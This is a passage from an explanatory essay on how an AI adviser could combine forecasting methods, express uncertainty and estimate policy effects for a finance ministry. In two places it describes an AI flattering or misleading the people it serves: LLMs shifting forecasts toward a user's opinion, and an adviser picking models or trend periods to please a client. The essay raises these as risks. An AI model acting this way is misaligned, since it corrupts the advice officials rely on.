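Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with *conformal prediction*, which replaces a model's stated uncertainty with its record of past errors. Suppose an adviser's last nine errors, from smallest to largest, were 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9 and 3.0 points. If the next error is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places before, between or after these, it has an 80 percent chance of being no larger than the eighth, 1.9. The adviser therefore sets the range at 1.9 points either side of the new forecast. With this kind of correction, the 99 percent ranges contained the answer about 99 percent of the time, and the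 interval score fell by 54 percent.

The method assumes that the next error will resemble past ones, but a structural break can make that assumption false. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals*, gives more weight to errors from periods similar to the present and adjusts the range as new results arrive. In a test on 48 economic and financial series, Oancea's method stayed closest to its stated coverage, including during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023. A rival method gave narrower ranges but fell short of its stated coverage on 20 of the series, so a central bank might reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

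Correcting the width of a range does not help if an LLM shifts the whole forecast toward the user's opinion. In tests by He and by Lee and colleagues, models became much less accurate when the prompt contained an invented consensus or a false result from another country. Those tests concerned policy effects, but a ministry could check baseline forecasts for the same problem by asking the same question several times with different opinions attached. Suppose the model forecasts inflation of 3.8 percent for a minister who blames government deficits, and 2.4 percent for one who thinks supply problems will soon pass. If neither minister supplied new data, the 1.4-point gap comes from their opinions. The ministry should leave those opinions out of the prompt.

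### Fan charts and probability words

Fan charts are one standard way for institutions to report uncertainty. The Bank of England began publishing them for inflation in 1996. Each chart shows past inflation as a line that spreads into shaded bands over the forecast period. The darkest band contains the central 30 percent of the probability, and the whole fan contains 90 percent. For a forecast of 3.0 percent with a typical error of 1.5 points, the darkest band would run from 2.4 to 3.6 percent and the whole fan from 0.5 to 5.5.

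A fan chart shows that uncertainty grows with time, but readers can easily mistake the darkest band for the likely range, even though inflation should fall outside it 70 percent of the time. Bernanke's 2024 review recommended that the Bank of England drop the charts, partly because the public paid them little attention.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, assigns numbers to probability words. US intelligence agencies do the same with a different scale.

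| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

A 60 percent chance of recession would be called "likely" in an intelligence report but only "about as likely as not" in an IPCC one. People who have not seen either scale disagree even more about what these words mean, so an AI adviser should always print the number next to the word.

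Both systems also separate probability from confidence in the evidence. The IPCC bases its confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. US intelligence rules forbid analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The distinction is useful for economic advice. An adviser might give a 50 percent chance of recession after a detailed analysis, or because it knows almost nothing. A minister has more reason to wait for better information in the second case.

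### A statement in two sentences

A forecaster can turn a track record into a range with very little calculation. Suppose the forecast for next year's inflation is 3.0 percent and the method's past RMSE is 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, 80 percent of them fall within 1.28 RMSEs of zero:

$$3.0 \pm 1.28 \times 1.5 = 3.0 \pm 1.9$$

The 80 percent interval is therefore 1.1 to 4.9 percent. The same assumptions give a 25 percent chance of inflation above 4 percent. If the method had beaten "same as last year" with a relative error of 0.90 over 40 forecasts, the adviser could write:

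> Our central forecast for inflation next year is 3.0 percent, with an 80 percent chance that it will be between 1.1 and 4.9 percent. In 40 past forecasts, this method's typical error was 10 percent smaller than the error from assuming inflation would stay the same (a relative error of 0.90).

The range can change a decision even when the central forecast stays the same. Suppose a finance ministry is setting aside money for pensions that rise with inflation, and each euro it is short costs four times as much as each euro left over. It should budget for the rate that inflation has an 80 percent chance of not exceeding, which is about 4.3 percent. A ministry that saw only the central forecast of 3.0 percent would set aside too little.

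The adviser should check the assumptions. If past forecasts had been 0.5 points too low on average, the adviser should raise the central forecast to 3.5, and the interval would become 1.7 to 5.3 percent. The 40 forecasts may also contain less information than they seem to. If the adviser made one each quarter for a year ahead, they overlap and cover only about ten separate years. With ten independent errors, an RMSE of 1.5 could reflect a true typical error anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.6 points, and a 10 percent advantage over the naive benchmark could easily be luck.

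A statement like this follows the main lessons of these experiments, though none of them tested one on ministers. It gives a numerical range instead of a vague hedge, specifies what the percentage refers to, and compares the method's errors with those of a simple alternative. It also includes the number of past forecasts, which officials may find easier to use than an interval.

Saying that "economists are usually wrong" misreports the evidence. In this example, the forecast will miss by more than 0.05 points about 97 percent of the time and by more than 2 points about 18 percent of the time, so whether it is "usually wrong" depends on how large a miss counts as wrong. The slogan also omits how economic models compare with naive rules, which miss too. The models have often done no better than naive rules at forecasting inflation, but some have done better at other horizons and for other variables.

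It also encourages a minister to dismiss economists' advice on policy effects because of their record on baseline forecasts. The two-sentence statement could cause the same confusion if an adviser used it to answer the wrong question. If the minister asks how a tax cut would affect inflation, the adviser should express the uncertainty as the range of effects that credible studies and assumptions imply, not as an RMSE of 1.5 points from past inflation forecasts.

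## How an AI adviser can combine theory, trend and experiment

A ministry that wants to know next year's inflation and the effect of a tax cut needs an adviser that can use several kinds of evidence. Forecasters disagree about which kind should come first.

### Where to start

Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong would start with a simple method. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. Simple methods were at least as accurate as complex ones in 84 percent of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 percent larger on average.

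Green and Armstrong, however, count a method as simple if the people using the forecast can understand it. That can include an average of several forecasts or a model built from well-established causes. Their result is therefore better evidence against methods that nobody in the ministry can explain than against theory. They also judged for themselves which methods were simple, and many of the comparisons were of forecasts for things like product sales and television audiences.

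In a 2024 column for Business Day, a South African newspaper, the economists Steenkamp and Roos argue that theory should take priority. They compare a theory-free AI forecast to medicine from a doctor who offers no diagnosis. A shop can use past purchases to predict whether a customer will buy a loaf of bread, but only while much else stays the same. A change in taxes or interest rates affects both the shopper and the price of the loaf. Their argument is strong for policy effects but weaker for baseline forecasts, because a forecast with clear assumptions can still be less accurate than predicting last year's figure again.

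*Economic Predicting Is Not What It Seems*, a column in New Zealand's Pundit, takes a position between these two. It accepts that simple statistical models usually forecast better, but argues that governments need economists to advise on policy and to respond to crises unlike any in the data. It compares a forecasting team to a fire brigade, which a town keeps even when there are no fires.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, would let a forecaster use a cause only if it rests on well-established theory, an obvious relationship or an experiment, and they distrust effects estimated from non-experimental data. That standard is hard to meet for national taxes, which governments seldom randomise.

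In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed that an average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one, so an adviser can combine methods instead of choosing one.

### The best weight on theory

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces Bates and Granger's example of forecasting airline passenger miles in 1953. Two statistical methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while the average of their forecasts had a mean squared error of 150. In July, one forecast was 24 too high and the other was 10 too low, so their average was 7 too high.

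The same idea works for a theory-based forecast and a naive one. Let *T* and *N* be their RMSEs, *r* the correlation between their errors, and *w* the weight on theory. If neither forecast is too high or too low on average, the combination has a mean squared error of

$$w^2T^2 + (1-w)^2N^2 + 2w(1-w)\,rTN$$

This is smallest when

$$w = \frac{N^2 - rTN}{T^2 + N^2 - 2rTN}$$

Suppose the theory has an RMSE of 2 points and the naive forecast 1.5. The theory's relative error is 1.33, so an adviser choosing between the two would reject it. But if their errors are unrelated, the best weight on theory is 0.36, and the combined forecast has an RMSE of 1.2, lower than that of either method alone.

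| Correlation of errors | Best weight on theory | RMSE with best weight | RMSE with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.64 |

The benefit shrinks as the two methods' errors become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.75, the best weight for the theory is zero. Above that, the weight is negative, which means moving the forecast away from the theory's prediction. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that, in general, both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the smaller RMSE divided by the larger, here 1.5/2.

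### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An adviser has to estimate *T*, *N* and *r* from past errors. Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average of forecasts is more accurate than a combination with carefully estimated weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this result the "forecast combination puzzle".

Much of the explanation is that a mistaken weight has a cost. If the best weight is *w*\*, using *w* instead adds this much to the mean squared error:

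$$(w - w^*)^2\,(T^2 + N^2 - 2rTN)$$

If the errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.36, so an equal weight of 0.50 is off by 0.14. An estimated weight is therefore worth using only if it is typically off by less than that. A weight estimated from ten independent years of past errors would typically be off by at least 0.15, even if nothing about the economy changed. Claeskens and colleagues show that estimating the weights from the same data as the forecasts can also bias the combination.

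*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists other explanations for the puzzle. Structural breaks can make past weights misleading, and if all the forecasts contain little information, the best weights may be close to equal. The difference between weighting schemes is often too small to matter. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that standard tests of accuracy can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones.

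Equal weights still reduce accuracy when one method is poor. In the table, with a correlation of 0.50, the plain average has a larger error than the naive forecast alone. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) concludes from 50 years of research that simple averages work best when the methods are accurate and differ from one another. An adviser should therefore drop methods with clearly bad records before averaging the rest.

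Liu and Vasnev found that a simple correction can also improve averaged forecasts. In the airline example, when one forecast was too high, the next tended to be too high as well. Adding half of the last error to the next forecast cut the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger gain than averaging had brought. Half was also a good starting point for correcting forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Commercial forecasters made similar corrections in the 1970s, as Lucas described. The correction takes longer to help with year-ahead forecasts, because the latest known error comes from a forecast made a year earlier.

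An LLM could instead choose how much weight to give each expert's forecast. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, gave Qwen, a Chinese LLM, individual forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey and the experts' recent records. Its combined forecasts for a year ahead had errors about 11 percent smaller than those of a plain average. The gain was largest for output growth. There was no significant gain for inflation, or for the three indicators together two years ahead. The prompt stated the date of each forecast, so Qwen may have drawn on some outcomes in its training data. Until a live test confirms the result, a ministry has little reason to prefer an LLM's weights to a plain average.

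### Theory inside a learning model

Researchers have also tried to build theory into the forecasting model itself. Chib and colleagues trained their transformer mostly on data simulated with a DSGE model. They fitted the DSGE model to US data from 1947 to 1959, drew 10,000 plausible sets of parameter values, and simulated 1,000 quarters of an imaginary economy from each set.

They then divided each variable into ten ranges, so that a transformer could predict the next range much as an LLM predicts the next word. They trained seven small transformers, one for each variable, and tested their one-quarter-ahead forecasts on 31 quarters from late 2017 to mid-2025. The interest-rate model picked the right range 71 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a VAR. For inflation, both were right only 19 percent of the time, but the VAR assigned a high probability to the wrong range far more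 often.

Accuracy on interest rates fell to 58 percent when 90 percent of the data was real instead of 10 percent. That suggests the simulated data helped, but it doesn't show that the economics behind the data was right, because data simulated from a purely statistical model might have helped as much. A VAR is also easy to beat on a variable as persistent as the interest rate. A forecast of "same range as last quarter" would be harder to beat.

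Other hybrids use theory to shape a neural network. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) describes a network by Goulet Coulombe that follows the form of a Phillips curve. Separate parts of the network estimate inflation expectations and the output gap (how far output is from its normal level), so economists can see what each contributes to the forecast.

Adding structure to a model can also make its forecasts worse. *SciML in the Wild* (Anand, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of model for forecasting annual data in 23 countries. Models that included rules of thumb, such as growth returning to its average, usually did worse than a plain ARIMA model, which itself did worse than a constant forecast in most of the countries. These rules did not come from economic theory, so the result is a warning about badly chosen assumptions rather than evidence against DSGE models.

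Theory may be worth more when conditions change. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, argues that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more valuable than one that is very accurate in a single setting. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) tested this on people's choices between lotteries and found that economic models carried over to new data sets more reliably than two machine-learning methods did. A new tax policy is also a new setting, but a result about lottery choices may not apply to national inflation.

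Liang also describes a way to measure how much a theory misses, called *completeness*:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{theory's error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

Suppose the error is 1.5 for the naive forecast, 1.4 for the theory and 1.2 for the best machine-learning method. The theory's completeness is then 0.33, because it reduces the naive forecast's error by a third as much as the machine-learning method does with the same data. Economists therefore have a reason to look for a better theory. If completeness were close to 1, they would need new data to predict better. But economic series are short, so the best achievable error is uncertain.

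### The ministry's question, step by step

An AI adviser could apply these findings through a fixed procedure. Suppose a finance ministry asks whether its income-tax cut will push inflation above 3 percent next year.

The adviser first classifies the question. This one combines a baseline forecast (inflation without the cut) with a policy-effect question (how much the cut would add to inflation). The adviser should answer them separately and check that the baseline does not already include the cut.

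The AI adviser first states the naive forecast as a baseline. If inflation was 3.4 percent over the past year, the naive forecast for next year is also 3.4 percent. The ministry can then see how much each later step changes the forecast.

Next, the adviser adjusts for causes it can name and support with evidence. Suppose a rise in sales tax added 0.6 points to prices early in the past year. Unless the government raises the tax again, that increase will drop out of the annual rate, which leaves 2.8 percent. The evidence could be price data from before and after the tax rise. An impression that consumers are nervous would not justify an adjustment without a record of how inflation has changed when consumers were nervous in the past.

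A structural model gives a second forecast of 2.2 percent because it predicts that wage growth will slow. The adviser has no good estimate of the best weights for the two forecasts, so it takes the simple average of 2.8 and 2.2 percent, which is 2.5 percent.

Estimating the tax cut's effect on inflation requires a causal chain through output. Suppose the cut directly adds demand worth 0.5 percent of GDP. If the ministry uses the CBO's range of one-year multipliers, output would rise by between 0.2 and 0.95 percent, with a central estimate of about 0.6. Suppose each extra percent of output adds 0.1 percentage points to inflation in one model and 0.3 in another. The tax cut would then add about 0.0 to 0.3 points to inflation, with a central estimate of 0.1.

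An experiment could improve part of this chain. If a government had paid tax rebates to households in randomly chosen months, economists could measure how much of the money people spent. They could not measure the effect on inflation in the same way, because households that received the money early faced the same prices as those that received it late. The adviser would still need a model to estimate how the spending affected inflation.

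| Step | Inflation, percent |
|---|---|
| Same as last year | 3.4 |
| Adjusted for the sales tax | 2.8 |
| Structural model | 2.2 |
| Baseline, average of 2.8 and 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Effect of the tax cut | +0.1 (range 0.0 to 0.3) |
| Forecast with the tax cut | 2.6 |

The adviser should show the ministry the whole table. The gap between the 2.8 and 2.2 percent forecasts comes from a disagreement about wages, which officials can investigate. But the gap does not measure uncertainty, because both methods could be wrong in the same direction. The adviser should base the range around 2.6 percent on past forecast errors. If the typical error is 1.5 points, inflation has roughly a 40 percent chance of exceeding 3 percent, and the tax cut accounts for only about 2 or 3 percentage points of that chance.

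Armstrong and colleagues advise forecasters to shrink uncertain effects towards zero. That suits a baseline forecast but can mislead a minister about a policy's effect, as Kleinberg and colleagues showed. The adviser should therefore give the full range for the tax cut's effect.

Finally, the adviser records the forecast and scores it later. The record should include the data, the model version, the assumed policy and the reason for each adjustment. Coroneo notes that Bernanke, in his review, asked the Bank of England to keep detailed records of its judgemental adjustments so that staff could check whether those adjustments had contributed to errors.

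Suppose the government cuts the tax and inflation turns out to be 3.1 percent. With 0.1 points added for the cut, the "same as last year" forecast misses by 0.4 points, the sales-tax adjustment by 0.2, the structural model by 0.8 and the average by 0.5. One year is far too little evidence to rank the methods. Coroneo recommends scoring methods over successive shorter periods as well as the whole record, because the best method can change.

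The ministry can learn almost nothing about the effect of the tax cut from the outcome. With a typical forecast error of 1.5 points, it would need about 900 independent years to estimate an effect of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.05 points. It has to test the causal chain in other ways, such as by checking whether the same assumptions predict how much households spend in an experiment.

### When to leave the trend

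Armstrong and colleagues say that forecasters should demand evidence for the common claim that old patterns no longer apply. They blame the belief that "things are different now" for disastrous forecasts during speculative bubbles. But they would depart from a trend when an important cause is about to change, such as before a large cut in corporate taxes or the removal of a tariff.

An adviser should be able to name the cause, say when it will take effect and show what similar changes have done before. A government's decision to stop fixing its exchange rate might meet this standard. The ministry's tax cut is also a named cause, but its estimated effect is 0.1 points, so it justifies only a small adjustment to the forecast.

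Sometimes the direction of a cause's effect is clearer than its size. Armstrong and Fred Collopy studied time series whose past trend ran against the direction in which experts expected the underlying causes to push them. Ignoring the trend and forecasting no change reduced errors by about 31 percent on average. The experts had to judge only the direction, which is much easier than judging how far the series will move.

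If a break from the trend is possible but uncertain, the adviser can adjust the forecast part of the way. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that inflation will settle 2 points above the trend. The expected squared error from this source is 1.2 if the adviser keeps to the trend and 2.8 if the adviser assumes the break. Adding 0.6 points (30 percent of 2) to the trend forecast reduces the error to 0.84. Under squared error, adding the full 2 points is better than adding nothing only if the break is more likely than not. The adviser should also show the ministry both scenarios, since inflation will probably not end up 0.6 points above the trend in either.

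A run of forecast errors in the same direction can reveal a break that nobody predicted, but slowly. If errors are independent and equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that four in a row fall on the same side is 12.5 percent, and for six it is about 3 percent. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so their runs are more common. While the adviser waits for clearer evidence, adding half of the latest error to the next forecast is a reasonable hedge.

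Averaging forecasts from several models also helps. Wang and colleagues explain that models adapt to a break at different speeds, so an average is less exposed to the failure of any one of them. *Predictive economics* (2025) warns that machine-learning forecasts can get worse after breaks, particularly when the models lack economic guidance or don't account for how people respond.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

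Armstrong and colleagues reviewed experiments on 28 forecasting guidelines, several of which match steps in this procedure. The evidence is very uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Separate the baseline from the policy effect | Formal arguments |
| Start from a simple forecast | 97 comparisons, 84 percent of which found simple methods as good or better |
| Adjust for named causes | One paper on trends that conflict with causes, with errors 31 percent smaller |
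| Average different methods | 14 papers, with errors 15 percent smaller on average |
| Take effects from experiments or several models | Good evidence for averaging experts' predictions of experiments, little for national taxes |
| Show disagreement | Related experiments on ranges and confidence, but no test of this format |
| Record and score forecasts | A proposal, though reviewers of central banks recommend it |

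Averaging has the best support. The figures for the other guidelines may be too favourable, because Armstrong and colleagues reviewed the evidence for their own rules, and much of it comes from business forecasting. Critics published counterexamples in which a guideline made forecasts worse, and argued that the right method depends on the situation. *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) replies that the critics did not challenge the logic or the evidence. But a rule that helps on average can still make some forecasts worse, so a ministry should test each rule on the ministry's own data.

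Having an AI adviser carry out the complete procedure is a proposal. A ministry could test the baseline steps cheaply by having one copy of an LLM follow them while another answers without them. Using dozens of monthly data series, it could have useful results within a year or two.

### Theories that please the client

Green and Armstrong suggest that complex methods are popular partly because human forecasters can use them to support a client's plans. The ministry's question gives an AI adviser the same opportunity, because defensible models give different answers. The adviser could use a low multiplier and the model with the weaker link to inflation to tell a minister that the tax cut would add 0.02 points, or a high multiplier and the model with the stronger link to tell the minister's opponents that it would add 0.29.

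An analyst can also choose the period of a trend to get the forecast a client wants. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study in which extrapolation from 5 years of data predicted rising fertility, while 30 years of data predicted a fall. They recommend using the longest relevant series so that nobody can pick a convenient starting point. For inflation, however, including the 1970s made some later forecasts worse. A ministry could instead fix the period and the set of models before anyone proposes a policy, and report the results for other periods alongside.

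Armstrong and colleagues also suggest hiding the purpose of a forecast from the forecaster, although they found no experiments on whether this helps. With an LLM, staff could easily do this by requesting the baseline in a separate session that does not mention the tax cut or who supports it.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can affect what it predicts. Suppose firms and unions use the ministry's forecast *F* when they set prices and wages, so that inflation is

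$$\pi = 1.8 + 0.4F$$

An inflation forecast of 3.0 percent comes true. If the ministry forecasts 4.0 percent, inflation rises to 3.4 percent. The error is only 0.6 points, although the forecast was a full point higher than the accurate one and raised inflation by 0.4 points.

A warning can prove wrong because policymakers acted on it. If a central bank raises interest rates in response to a forecast of 4 percent inflation, and inflation ends up at 2.5 percent, the forecast looks bad but may have been very useful. Scoring it as an ordinary error would teach the AI adviser to give fewer warnings.

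Publishing a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, a problem central banks already face. Coroneo cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's published interest-rate projections reduced uncertainty in financial markets, and that a central bank's earlier announcements may influence its later decisions. An AI adviser should therefore state which policy each forecast assumes, and staff should record who saw the forecast and what they did in response. When it issues a warning, the adviser could publish one forecast that assumes unchanged interest rates and another that assumes the response it expects, such as a rate rise. If rates then rise, the ministry can score the second forecast.

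### Many governments, one model

Wang and colleagues point out that averaging forecasts brings little benefit when they rely on the same information and similar techniques. Suppose ten ministries each use an AI adviser whose forecasts typically miss by 1.5 points. If the advisers' errors were independent, the average of the ten forecasts would typically miss by about 0.5 points. If the advisers all ran on the same LLM and their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the average would typically miss by about 1.4 points.

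The damage could be larger than the forecast error. If the shared model underestimated how much austerity reduces output, many governments might cut spending at once, and each would also export less to the others. Official forecasters made roughly this mistake about Europe in 2010 without any AI, because they relied on similar assumptions about the fiscal multiplier.

The evidence that LLMs would repeat a shared forecasting error is indirect. In the live test by Zhao and colleagues, four agents built on models from three companies all erred in the same direction at each of three sharp reversals, so buying from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent shared errors. A ministry would get more protection from keeping a naive forecast and a structural model that its own economists maintain, and from checking how closely the LLM's past errors match the errors of both. Governments could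 also compare their advisers' assumptions before they act, since agreement among ten forecasts that all use the same multiplier is not independent evidence that the multiplier is right.
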